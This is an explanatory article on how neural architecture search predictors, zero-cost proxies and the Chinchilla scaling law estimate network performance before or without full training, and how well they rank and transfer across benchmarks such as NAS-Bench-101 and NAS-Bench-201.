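# Can performance predictors built from architecture encodings forecast a model's capabilities before it is trained?

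## What a performance predictor is and what it is asked to predict

A neural network's architecture specifies which operations the network applies to an input and how the result of each operation feeds into the others. Neural architecture search automates the choice of architecture. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, define the task as finding, within a computing budget, the architecture with the highest validation accuracy (accuracy on examples held back from training) after training on a fixed dataset with a fixed procedure. The set of architectures that a search may choose from is its search space. Common search spaces range from a few thousand architectures to more than 10^20.

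Comparing candidates by training them all takes a great deal of computation. Zoph and Le, whose 2017 paper revived interest in the field, ran 800 graphics processors for two weeks. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimate that training every network in one well-known search space would take roughly 25 years of time on Google's TPU chips, even though those networks are small and classify tiny images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *RiPPLE* that most of a search's computation still goes into architectures that the search later discards.

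In *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?*, White, Zela and colleagues (2021) define a performance predictor as any function that estimates an architecture's final accuracy, or its place in a ranking, without training it fully. The most common type is a statistical model fitted to a sample of trained networks. Its input is an architecture encoding, a description of the network's structure that the model can process. Whether the same approach could forecast a large language model's capabilities before it is trained depends a good deal on details that are easy to overlook when the networks are small.

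### Encode, train, fit, query

Wen and colleagues use about the plainest version of the procedure:

1. Draw N architectures at random from the search space and encode each one.
2. Train all N and record their validation accuracies.
3. Fit a regression from encoding to accuracy.
4. Query the regression on a large number of untrained architectures, train the K with the highest predictions, and keep whichever does best.

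They set N at 172, which is 0.04% of the search space. A query takes less than a second, so nearly all the compute goes to the N + K training runs. Step 4 also means the method can tolerate prediction errors. If K is large, the exact order of the predictions hardly matters, because the finalists are all trained and compared. Someone forecasting a single very large model has no such check, so the prediction itself has to be good.

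The search space comes from *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019), which trained about 423,000 image classifiers and published the results as a table. The networks all share one skeleton, a stack of nine copies of a small module called a cell, and differ only inside the cell. A cell has up to seven nodes. Two are the input and the output, and each of the others performs one of three standard image operations (3×3 convolution, 1×1 convolution or 3×3 max-pooling).

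A cell with four nodes is small enough to encode by hand. Let node 1 be the input, node 2 a 3×3 convolution, node 3 a max-pooling step and node 4 the output. The input feeds both middle nodes, and both feed the output. In the adjacency matrix, a 1 in row i and column j means that node i feeds node j:

```
        to 1  to 2  to 3  to 4
from 1    0     1     1     0
from 2    0     0     0     1
from 3    0     0     0     1
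from 4    0     0     0     0
```

Data only flows forward, so every entry on or below the diagonal is zero, and the six entries above it record all the connections: 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. A list of operations follows. With 1 for input, 2 for 3×3 convolution, 3 for 1×1 convolution, 4 for max-pooling and 5 for output, the list is 1, 2, 4, 5. The whole encoding is then ten numbers: 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5. *A Study on Encodings for Neural Architecture Search* (White, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2020) gives the length for n nodes as n(n−1)/2 + n.

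This encoding can give one network several codes, because the numbering of the middle nodes is arbitrary. If the pooling step becomes node 2 and the convolution node 3, the network stays the same but its list of operations turns into 1, 4, 2, 5. A regression treats the two codes as different inputs unless its designer accounts for the equivalence. Seven-node cells have about 510 million possible codes, but only 423,000 distinct networks remained after Ying and colleagues removed the invalid graphs and the duplicates. Encoding the set of paths from input to output gives each network a single code, but two different networks can then share that code. Other researchers use summary measures of the network instead of its full wiring diagram. *From Regression to Inference* (Deng and Xiao, 2026) describes each NAS-Bench-101 cell by 13 measures, including the count of each operation, the number of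 edges and the number of trainable parameters in the full network.

### One dataset and one recipe behind every label

None of these encodings describes the images, the learning rate or the length of training, because Ying and colleagues kept all of them constant. They did this because different training procedures can produce very substantial differences in performance, which would have hidden the effect of the architecture. Every network in their table trained on the same 40,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with the same optimizer and settings. They chose the settings through a coarse search for the best average accuracy across 50 random architectures.

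So a predictor fitted to this table estimates the effect of architecture with everything else fixed, which is narrower than predicting how good a network will be. In their survey, White and colleagues report that on DARTS, a search space of about 10^18 architectures, tuning the training settings can improve accuracy more than the architecture search does, and that the best settings can vary a lot between architectures. Changing the settings can therefore change how the networks rank, as well as raise or lower the accuracy of all of them. Two language models from different companies will usually differ in data, optimizer and amount of training as well as in architecture, and this kind of predictor has no input for those other differences.

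The labels are also noisy, since the same architecture gives slightly different results each time it is trained. Wen and colleagues considered someone with unlimited computing power who trains every network in the table once and picks the one with the highest validation accuracy. That network scored 95.15% on validation and 94.08% on the separate test images, where the best network in the table scored 94.32%. A predictor that reproduced every label perfectly would pick the same network.

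### Getting the order right and getting the level right

There are two common ways to score a predictor, and they can disagree completely. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between predicted and measured values. Rank correlation ignores the values and compares the orderings, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). One version, Kendall's tau, looks at every possible pair of networks and counts the pairs that the predictor puts in the right order. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ReNAS*, give the formula:

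tau = 2 × (pairs in the right order) / (all pairs) − 1

Take four made-up networks and two made-up predictors, P and Q, with accuracies in percent:

| Network | Measured | P's prediction | Q's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 94.0 | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| B | 93.5 | 89.2 | 93.1 |
| C | 93.0 | 89.4 | 93.2 |
| D | 92.0 | 88.0 | 93.3 |

Four networks make six pairs. P orders five of them correctly and reverses only B and C, so its tau is 2 × 5/6 − 1, or 0.67. (Spearman's rho, another common rank correlation, is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of rank positions, and is 0.8 here.) But P's mean absolute error is almost 4 points, and its prediction for the best network is below the worst network's true accuracy. Q's error is only about 0.7 points, but it ranks all four networks in reverse order, so its tau is −1.

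P is much better for architecture search. Xu and colleagues give the example of two networks whose true accuracies are 0.90 and 0.91. Predictions of 0.91 and 0.90 have the same squared error as predictions of 0.89 and 0.92, but only the first pair leads a search to the wrong network. Xu and colleagues therefore train their predictor on the order of pairs instead of on the accuracies. Yang and colleagues don't use accuracy as a label. They derive their labels from the training loss early in a run, so their predictor's scores aren't on an accuracy scale. They say the scores need no calibration because only the ranking is used.

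A predictor can rank architectures well overall and still fail to identify the best ones. Deng and Xiao, who train on a mix of accuracy and ordering, found that some methods with a higher Kendall's tau did not pick the best architectures. A predictor can achieve a high tau largely by distinguishing poor networks from decent ones.

P's error can at least be corrected. Adding 3.95 points to each of its predictions reduces the mean absolute error to 0.2. But calculating that correction requires measured accuracies from comparable networks, and nobody has those for a model that is larger than any yet built or made from new parts. This matters because most questions about a future AI system are about its level of performance, such as whether it will solve half of a set of programming problems, rather than about order, such as whether it will beat its predecessor.

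### Four targets, and what the forecaster has to go on

The easiest target to predict is the ranking of similar models. Factors the models share, such as the dataset or the training recipe, cancel out of the comparison, and an error that affects all the predictions equally doesn't change the ranking.

Pretraining loss is harder to predict because a forecast has to get its actual value right. This loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) during its main phase of training, and lower is better. Because it averages over an enormous number of small predictions, it is fairly smooth.

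Predicting a model's score on a downstream benchmark, which tests the finished model on tasks such as coding or answering questions, takes more steps than predicting its loss. The forecaster has to relate loss to score, although the relationship is fairly loose, and account for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into a product.

Whether a capability will appear at all is the hardest thing to predict. If every model in the sample scores zero on a task, a regression fitted to those scores will predict zero for the next model too, however large it is. The scores don't show at what point models would begin to succeed, so a forecast has to use other information, such as partial credit or results on an easier version of the task.

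The difficulty of these predictions also depends on what the forecaster knows. Wen and colleagues' regression uses the architecture alone, which works well only when the other choices are fixed. The full training configuration adds the data, the amount of training, and the optimizer and its settings. Results from smaller models of the same design show how that design and training recipe respond to scale. The start of the run gives a partial learning curve to extrapolate. White and colleagues, who compared 31 predictors, describe hybrid predictors that take both an encoding and a partial curve as input and say these tend to perform strongly. But each prediction then takes minutes or hours of training, even for small networks.

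A forecast from a partial curve requires some training, so it is not strictly a forecast made before training. Some methods are borderline. Zero-cost proxies are scores computed from an untrained network, usually with one batch of data, so they need a working copy of the network but no training. Yang and colleagues briefly train a few hundred chosen networks, then use encodings and zero-cost proxies to predict the performance of all the others, which can be completely untrained. The developer of a commercial model can have all four kinds of information, but an outsider may not even have the architecture.

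### The Chinchilla scaling law

Language-model developers have mostly relied on a much simpler kind of predictor. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of quantities such as model size and amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and used the results to design a larger model called Chinchilla. The formula is:

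L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the final pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model of the text, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text, with B and β playing the same roles for D.

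The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to finished training runs. The original values were inaccurate, and the DeepMind researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart, refitted the formula, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, doubling the parameters reduces the N term by about 21% and doubling the data reduces the D term by about 22%, while E stays the same.

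Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with about the same computing budget, has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Both are far larger than anything in the fit. The formula gives these losses:

| Constants | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original (unrounded) | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| Corrected | 2.00 | 1.97 |

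Both sets of constants give Chinchilla a lower predicted loss than Gopher, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher across a wide range of tests. But the losses predicted by the two sets differ by 0.03 to 0.05, about as much as the gap between the two models. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E alone at 0.03. An error in E shifts the predictions for both models equally, so it changes their predicted losses but not their order.

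The formula is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), and it can be extended to more inputs by adding two constants for each. In its standard form, though, only N carries any information about the network's structure. Hoffmann and colleagues list the learning rate, batch size, optimizer and ratio of width to depth among the other choices that matter, but they set these from earlier work and rules of thumb instead of modeling them. The formula therefore predicts the same loss for any two transformers (the standard design for language models) with the same N and D, even if their architectures differ in other ways.

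## Tests on small networks from a fixed search space

In *Peephole*, Deng, Yan and Lin (2017) tried to predict a network's accuracy from its architecture before training it. Their method makes a prediction in less than a second, whereas competing methods extrapolated from a partial learning curve, usually the first quarter, and so needed part of a training run for each prediction.

Its encoding gives each layer four integers. They stand for the layer's type (convolution, max-pooling, an activation function and so on), the width and height of its kernel (the patch of the image that each output depends on), and the ratio of output channels to input channels, rounded to one of eight values between 0.25 and 3. A 3×3 convolution that doubles the number of channels is type 1, width 3, height 3, ratio 2. The prediction then takes three steps:

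1. Lookup tables turn the integers into vectors, and joining these gives one vector per layer.
2. An LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, goes through the layers from first to last.
3. A small neural network takes the final summary and an epoch number (the number of passes through the training data) and outputs an accuracy.

All three parts learn together from trained networks. Peephole takes the epoch number as an input because accuracy changes during training, so in principle it can predict the whole learning curve. But Deng and colleagues fitted it only to final-epoch accuracies, and their published results don't test its predictions for earlier epochs.

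They generated random blocks of up to ten layers and stacked them in a fixed skeleton. For CIFAR-10, they trained 844 networks to fit the predictor and 800 to test it. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained 471 and 400, respectively. They trained every network with the same optimizer and settings, and fit a separate predictor for each dataset.

On CIFAR-10, Peephole's Kendall's tau was 0.77. Two learning-curve methods scored 0.62 and 0.54 on the same networks, even though they used data from the start of each training run. Peephole's mean squared error was 0.0010, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3 percentage points. On MNIST the typical error was a little under 2 points, but tau fell to 0.50. Most of the MNIST networks score close to 98%, so even small prediction errors can put them in the wrong order.

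These are good results, but the CIFAR-10 test networks ranged from 48% to 88% accuracy, so some of the 0.77 probably comes from separating bad networks from decent ones. Peephole also did well at the top of the range. The network with the highest predicted accuracy (87.5%) reached 88.1%, which matched the best in the test set to the nearest percentage point. Deng and colleagues scaled this network up and trained it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It reached 71.9% accuracy, slightly more than VGG-13, a well-known hand-designed network with over three times as many parameters.

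### Shared benchmarks

Deng and colleagues had to train well over a thousand networks of their own, and anyone with a rival method would have had to do something similar. Published tables of trained networks removed most of that cost and let researchers test many predictors on the same architectures. White and colleagues used four of them in their comparison of 31 predictors:

| Benchmark | Size of search space | Trained networks | Data | Epochs |
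| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAS-Bench-101 | about 423,000 | all | CIFAR-10 | up to 108 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 15,625 | all, on each dataset | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet16-120 | 200 |
| NAS-Bench-301 | about 10^18 | 23,000 | CIFAR-10 | 100 |
| NAS-Bench-NLP | about 10^53 | 14,000 | Penn Treebank | 50 |

Every cell in NAS-Bench-201 has four nodes, with a connection between each pair. The architectures differ only in which of five operations is on each of the six connections. This gives 5^6 = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct networks. CIFAR-100 has more categories than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet16-120 is a subset of ImageNet with smaller images.

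NAS-Bench-301 covers the DARTS search space, which contains too many networks to train them all. It uses a predictor fitted to a sample of trained networks to estimate the accuracies of the rest. Testing a new predictor against those estimates would mean comparing one predictor with another, so White and colleagues used only the networks that had actually been trained.

NAS-Bench-NLP is the only one of the four that involves language. Its networks are LSTM variants with up to 25 nodes per cell, trained on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text.

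### Thirty-one predictors on the same networks

White and colleagues scored each predictor under different limits on initialization time and query time. Initialization happens once, before any predictions, and for a supervised predictor nearly all of that time goes to training example networks. Query time is the time it takes to make a prediction for each new architecture. They tested 11 initialization limits and 14 query limits, for 154 combinations. For each combination, they drew 200 random test architectures, calculated Kendall's tau between predicted and measured accuracy, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. They also gave every supervised predictor the same 15 minutes of automatic tuning, because some published versions were already heavily tuned and others had never been run on this kind of search space.

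On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, only seven of the 31 predictors came first at even one budget. XGBoost, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, came first with a tau of 0.73 when the budget was a million seconds of initialization and ten seconds per query.

White and colleagues equate 18 million seconds with 1,000 trained networks, so a million seconds should be enough to train about 55. That conversion is rough at best, because their appendix also reports results for supervised predictors at budgets slightly below the average training time of a single network. The true number is probably higher. In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) fitted XGBoost to 100 networks from the same search space and got a Spearman's rho of only 0.64 on CIFAR-100, and rho is usually higher than tau on the same data.

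With few training examples, graph neural networks (which process the wiring diagram directly) and methods that generate extra synthetic examples did best, but boosted trees like XGBoost overtook them when there were many examples. Using results from the start of each network's training also helped a lot. One hybrid predictor, which combined the encoding with a partial learning curve, had a tau of 0.67 after training each new network for about a minute and 0.82 after about 15 minutes, which is roughly 5% of a full run.

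White and colleagues found that two zero-cost proxies, each computed in three seconds, beat every supervised predictor on NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, even when the predictors had 30 hours of initialization. By the same rough conversion, 30 hours is only enough to train about six networks, so the result shows how little a supervised predictor can do with a handful of examples. None of the zero-cost proxies did well on the much larger DARTS space.

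### How the encoding changes the result

The supervised predictors in these tests all learn from accuracies, but they receive the architecture in different forms. Akhauri and Abdelfattah (2024) compared the main encodings in *Encodings for Prediction-based Neural Architecture Search*. They fed most of them into the same small neural network, trained it to rank pairs of architectures correctly, and measured Kendall's tau on thousands of other architectures. Each column heading gives the number of trained networks the predictor learned from.

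| Encoding | NAS-Bench-101, 72 | NAS-Bench-101, 729 | NAS-Bench-201, 78 | NAS-Bench-301, about 295 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjacency matrix | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Paths | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.40 | not given |
| 13 zero-cost proxies | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Arch2Vec (learned without accuracies) | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| CATE (learned without accuracies) | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
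| FLAN (learned with accuracies) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| FLAN plus the 13 proxies | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

With the same 729 trained networks, changing the encoding moves tau from 0.35 to 0.83. The bottom row has the highest tau in every column, and 0.83, 0.79 and 0.72 are a fair summary of how well a good predictor ranks unseen networks from these three image search spaces. The training samples are also small compared with the spaces. (NAS-Bench-NLP isn't in the table, and there is reason to expect lower numbers there.)

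The adjacency matrix does poorly even though it contains the complete wiring, partly because its nodes are numbered arbitrarily. The effect of one entry also depends heavily on the others. Deleting one connection can cut the only route from input to output or make almost no difference, and a regression has to learn which from a few hundred examples.

The path encoding avoids both problems. It has one yes-or-no entry for every possible sequence of operations between input and output, which makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 entries in NAS-Bench-101. If a cell's input feeds a 3×3 convolution and a max-pooling step side by side, and both feed the output, its encoding has a "yes" for "3×3 convolution", a "yes" for "max-pooling", and a "no" for the other 362 entries. Each entry therefore describes a complete sequence of operations from input to output, and renumbering the nodes doesn't change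 the encoding.

Different networks can share a path encoding, but the lost information matters little. In their earlier study of encodings, White and colleagues found that the accuracies of NAS-Bench-101 networks with identical path encodings had an average standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points, against 5.55 points for the whole space. They could drop every path with more than three operations, leaving 40 entries in the encoding, without making the predictions worse. In their tests, path encodings were far better than adjacency matrices for training predictors. Akhauri and Abdelfattah say that study almost always favored adjacency matrices, which is wrong for training predictors and inconsistent with their own table.

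The 2021 comparison shows how easily a model can get credit for accuracy that comes from its encoding. On NAS-Bench-101, the best supervised predictor by a clear margin was BANANAS, an ensemble of neural networks that uses the path encoding. Simpler tree-based predictors overtook it when White and colleagues gave them the same encoding. On DARTS, where there are far more possible paths, BANANAS had the worst rank correlation of all the supervised predictors at high initialization budgets.

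Learned encodings vary the most. Arch2Vec compresses a wiring diagram into a short vector from which a second network can rebuild the diagram. That training task doesn't favor features that affect accuracy, and Arch2Vec has the lowest tau in three of the four columns. CATE places networks that need similar amounts of computation close together, which is more useful. FLAN, Akhauri and Abdelfattah's own predictor, is a graph neural network that learns its encoding while it learns to predict accuracy, so the encoding can keep the features that help with prediction. However, such an encoding may fit one task too closely, which matters when the predictor is used on another search space.

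### Scores from an untrained network

Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, give formulas for the main zero-cost proxies.

The gradient norm is one of the simplest measures. To compute it, researchers run one batch of images through the network, calculate the loss, and find the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. They then add up the lengths of the layers' gradient vectors. The assumption is that a network will train well if all its layers receive a usable signal.

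Synflow uses an input of all ones instead of images. It multiplies each weight by its gradient and sums the products over the whole network.

Jacobian covariance measures how differently the network responds to different images:

1. For each image in a batch, calculate how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel.
2. Calculate the correlation between these response patterns for every pair of images, and put the results in a matrix.
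3. Find the matrix's eigenvalues λ, and score the network as −Σ(λ + 1/λ), with a tiny constant added to each λ to avoid division by zero.

For two images whose response patterns have correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 − r and 1 + r. If r = 0, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is −4. If r = 0.9, they are 0.1 and 1.9, and the score is −(0.1 + 10 + 1.9 + 0.53), or about −12.5. A network that responds to both images in nearly the same way gets a much lower score, on the theory that it will have trouble learning to tell them apart.

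### How much of this is size

Bigger networks tend to be more accurate, and counting parameters or FLOPs (the arithmetic operations a network performs on one input) is easier than using a proxy or predictor. If a proxy or predictor can't predict accuracy better than these two counts, it probably captures little about the architecture beyond its size. The same check applies to any predictor for language models, where parameter count is already known to matter a great deal.

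Two studies ran this check on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10. The first is White and colleagues' 2021 comparison. The second is Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, who reran most of the existing proxies on all 15,625 architectures. Both report Kendall's tau:

| Score | 2021 comparison | 2026 comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter count | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| FLOPs | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Jacobian covariance | 0.58 | not listed |
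| Synflow | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Gradient norm | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| ZiCo | not included | 0.59 |
| MeCo | not included | 0.75 |

Most of the older proxies do no better than counting parameters, and some do much worse. MeCo, a newer proxy, is clearly better on this search space.

NAS-Bench-201 is a relatively easy test for proxies. Krishnakumar and colleagues computed 13 scores, including parameter count and FLOPs, on 28 combinations of search space and task. FLOPs and a proxy called nwot, which compares the patterns of active units that different images produce, had the highest rank correlations with performance overall. Several proxies that did well on NAS-Bench-201 did worse than parameter count and FLOPs elsewhere, and on a few tasks none of the 13 scores predicted performance well. Li and colleagues tested 200 image classifiers from outside the benchmarks, all trained on the full ImageNet dataset.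 Parameter count and FLOPs again tracked accuracy better than the proxies did.

Some proxies may measure little more than a network's size. Yang and colleagues cite Ning and colleagues' finding that Synflow is essentially a smooth parameter counter. This is plausible because Synflow's formula adds up one term for every weight. Krishnakumar and colleagues' results support a weaker version of this claim, since Synflow's correlation with parameter count was 0.57 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.62 on NAS-Bench-301. The description fits two other proxies better on NAS-Bench-301, where the correlation was 0.95 for nwot and 0.99 for Zen-score.

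To remove the effect of size, they also rescaled Synflow on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100 until its correlation with cell size (the number of working operations in the cell) was almost zero. Its correlation with accuracy fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. On ImageNet16-120, the same adjustment lowered the correlation with accuracy more, from 0.76 to 0.62. Cell size isn't quite the same as parameter count, but this is decent evidence that Synflow measures something besides size.

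How well parameter count predicts accuracy depends on the search space. On NAS-Bench-101 the plain correlation between the two is 0.09, so a predictor that reaches a tau of 0.83 there must be using the wiring and the operations. On NAS-Bench-301 the correlation is 0.47. Yang and colleagues also tested a space of 32,768 networks with identical wiring and different layer widths. Size is nearly the only thing that varies in that space, and parameter count alone had a Spearman's rho of 0.82 with accuracy.

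They conclude that no single proxy robustly beats parameter count or FLOPs on both kinds of space. In their results, though, MeCo ranked networks better than parameter count did on both NAS-Bench-201 and the space of different widths. But the performance of every existing method they tested, including MeCo, dropped sharply on at least one of their four main search spaces, so someone who doesn't know in advance which kind of space they are in can't tell which proxy to trust.

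### Combining proxies, and ranking the best networks

The main defense of proxies is that they work better together, because they measure different things. Krishnakumar and colleagues added all 13 proxy scores to the XGBoost predictor that had reached a rho of 0.64 from 100 trained networks, and rho rose to 0.91. It was still 0.91 when they removed the architecture encoding, so on this search space the encoding added almost nothing to the scores. Size alone can't explain the result, even though the scores include parameter count and FLOPs, because Yang and colleagues got a rho of only 0.73 from parameter count on the same networks and dataset.

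White and colleagues found something similar when they gave a supervised predictor the encoding, one zero-cost proxy and a measure of early training loss. At some budgets, its tau was 30% higher than the next-best method's. Dropping any of the three inputs made the results less consistent across budgets.

CoRA-NAS ranks all the architectures without using any accuracies. It ranks them separately by five signals (parameter count, Synflow, Jacobian covariance and two others) and merges the rankings with equal weight. It drops any signal that runs clearly opposite to the rest, as it did with Jacobian covariance on NAS-Bench-101. Averaged over the three NAS-Bench-201 datasets, the merged ranking had a rho of 0.93, against 0.72 for parameter count. On the space where only width varies, it did worse than parameter count, 0.75 against 0.82, presumably because the signals about wiring had no differences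 to measure and reduced the weight given to parameter count.

Yang and colleagues fixed this by training about 6% of the architectures for about 15% of the usual time, which takes 1% of the compute needed to train them all fully. They used the early learning curves to correct the ranking of the rest. Rho rose to 0.89 on the width space and was between 0.72 and 0.95 on the other three main spaces. On DARTS, the corrected ranking did only as well as ranking by parameter count. On NAS-Bench-NLP, both the merged ranking and the correction were weak, and a check of how well the encoding alone predicted performance gave 0.25, compared with 0.47 on the width space. The NAS-Bench-NLP results are discouraging for anyone interested in language models, although the networks in it are small and recurrent, quite unlike a modern transformer.

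These correlations are averages over a whole search space, and most networks in a search space are ones nobody would want to use. When Li and colleagues recalculated them for the top 5% of networks by accuracy, the correlations fell significantly for parameter count, FLOPs and most of the proxies. Size separates strong networks from weak ones fairly well but helps much less in choosing among the strong ones.

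Selecting a network by one of these scores can lose a lot of accuracy. On NAS-Bench-201 with ImageNet16-120, the best network classifies 47.3% of the test images correctly. Choosing by parameter count gives 41.4%, compared with 26.1% for Synflow and 25.1% for Jacobian covariance. Combining signals and adding some training helps. In Yang and colleagues' own selection test on CIFAR-100, networks chosen by the corrected CoRA ranking averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 70.7% for parameter count and 73.4% for the best available.

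Supervised predictors have a similar weakness with networks that closely resemble each other. White and colleagues took the five best of 50 random architectures and made 200 variants of them, each with at most three changes to an operation or a connection. They trained the predictors on close relatives of these variants, which should have helped. The zero-cost and learning-curve methods did about as well as on random architectures, but the supervised predictors did significantly worse, and many got worse still once the initialization budget passed a million seconds.

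## Tests on architectures unlike those the predictor was trained on

The predictors in the last section ranked new networks from the same search space as their training examples. A future model may lie outside every existing search space. A predictor would then have to work out-of-distribution, on inputs unlike the ones it learned from, and its encoding might not be able to represent the new design. For example, the NAS-Bench-101 matrix has room for seven nodes and codes for three operations, so it cannot represent an eighth node or attention, the central operation in a transformer.

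### Cells with more connections

A mild version of this test keeps the same benchmark and operations but uses more densely connected cells. In their study of encodings, White and colleagues trained a predictor on 1,000 NAS-Bench-101 cells with at most six nodes and seven edges. They used it to choose among 5,000 cells with six nodes and seven to nine edges. (They call the two sets disjoint, although the definitions overlap at six nodes and seven edges.) For each encoding, they looked up the measured errors of the ten cells predicted to perform best and averaged over 200 trials.

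The chosen cells had an average test error of 6.45% with the adjacency matrix and 6.62% with the path encoding, compared with 5.68% for the best network in the whole benchmark. The predictor still found good networks, but the usual order of the two encodings was reversed. White and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that denser cells contain paths that never occurred in the training cells, whereas every individual edge had occurred. An encoding that helps inside a search space can therefore hurt predictions outside it. The gap between the encodings is small, though, and they give no rank correlation and no comparison with a predictor trained on the denser cells, so it's unclear how much the change of space reduced the predictor's accuracy.

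### Encodings for any network

Larger changes need an encoding that covers both the old and the new space. Akhauri and Abdelfattah do this in FLAN, the graph neural network from the last section, by adding a number to each operation that identifies its search space, so one predictor can learn from several spaces. This only works for cell-based spaces. Each new space needs a new number, and retraining the predictor takes under ten minutes.

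*GENNAPE* (Mills, Han and colleagues, 2022) breaks every network down into basic operations. A "3×3 convolution" in NAS-Bench-101 consists of a convolution, a normalization step and an activation function, in that order. In NAS-Bench-201, the activation function comes first. NAS-Bench-101 also places operations on nodes, whereas NAS-Bench-201 places them on edges. GENNAPE removes both differences by making each basic operation a node, labeled with its type and the sizes of its input, output and weights.

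Another option is to leave the wiring out of the encoding. *Multi-Predict* (Akhauri and Abdelfattah, 2023) describes a network by a list of measurements, either its zero-cost proxy scores or its running times on several devices. The list has the same length for any network, but the proxy-based encoding depends on the quality of the proxies. It failed when Akhauri and Abdelfattah removed the proxies most closely correlated with accuracy.

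The most flexible encoding is text. A regression language model is a language model that outputs a number, in this case a performance score, after reading a description. Qin, Auras and colleagues (2025), in *ONNX-Net*, start from ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, and convert each file into lines like this simplified one:

```
Conv(1x3x32x32, 64x3x3x3, 64)(kernel_shape=3) --> Value1:1x64x32x32
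```

This line describes a convolution that takes one 32×32 color image, applies 64 filters and produces 64 channels. Describing a new kind of layer only requires adding a new word. An earlier regression language model, by Akhauri and four coauthors, takes input closer to the raw file. Qin and colleagues shorten the text and add details such as weight shapes. Trained on 2,500 networks from NAS-Bench-101, their version matched the rank correlation that the earlier model reached with 381,000.

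The predictor is a language model with about 400 million parameters, fine-tuned to put pairs of networks in the right order, so its scores are not estimates of accuracy.

### Leaving out a whole search space

Qin and colleagues also assembled ONNX-Bench, a collection of about 650,000 trained networks from seven search spaces. For their main test of transfer, they trained on about 163,000 of these, then repeated the training with one space left out each time. NATS-Bench in this table combines NAS-Bench-201 with the space of networks that differ only in layer width. The last two spaces are hierarchical, which means that their networks vary in overall layout as well as inside a repeated cell. The figures are Kendall's tau on networks held back from training:

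| Space tested | Trained on all spaces | Trained without this space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.772 | 0.529 |
| NATS-Bench | 0.788 | 0.390 |
| NAS-Bench-301 | 0.691 | 0.508 |
| hNAS-Bench-201 | 0.533 | 0.565 |
| einspace | 0.477 | 0.301 |

On average, tau falls from 0.65 to 0.46, which means the predictor orders about 73% of pairs correctly instead of about 83%. Guessing would get 50%. On einspace, the most varied of the five, it orders 65% correctly. These results are clearly better than chance, so some of what the predictor learns about architecture carries over to unfamiliar networks.

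The table has no size baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of that is just size. The NATS-Bench result of 0.390 is a reason for suspicion, because parameter count alone scores higher on each of the benchmark's two parts, with a tau of 0.54 to 0.58 on NAS-Bench-201 and a rho of 0.82 on the width space. These figures aren't strictly comparable with 0.390, which comes from ranking both parts together. Qin and colleagues also found that including input names and weight shapes in the text improved transfer more than any other detail, and weight shapes reveal how many parameters a network has.

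The exception is hNAS-Bench-201, where leaving the space out of training raised tau slightly, by 0.03. Qin and colleagues suggest that the space's own examples interfered with learning. The increase is weak evidence for this, because tau for hNAS-Bench-201 changes much more with other changes to the training mix, dropping to 0.214 when NAS-Bench-301 is left out instead.

### Transfer between two similar spaces

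The best-known transfer result is higher. Mills and colleagues trained GENNAPE on 50,000 NAS-Bench-101 networks and got a Spearman's rho of 0.815 on NAS-Bench-201 without further training. The tau on the same networks is 0.62, which is fairer to compare with the table above. They tested only 4,096 of the 15,625 architectures, leaving out every cell that uses the "none" operation (a missing connection). Qin and colleagues tested ONNX-Net on the full space after the same amount of training and got a rho of 0.747 and a tau of 0.57.

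This transfer is easier than most because the two spaces are closely related. Both stack copies of a small cell and use 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions, and both sets of accuracies come from CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues measure the distance between spaces by comparing how often each operation occurs, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (nothing in common). NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 are 0.23 apart.

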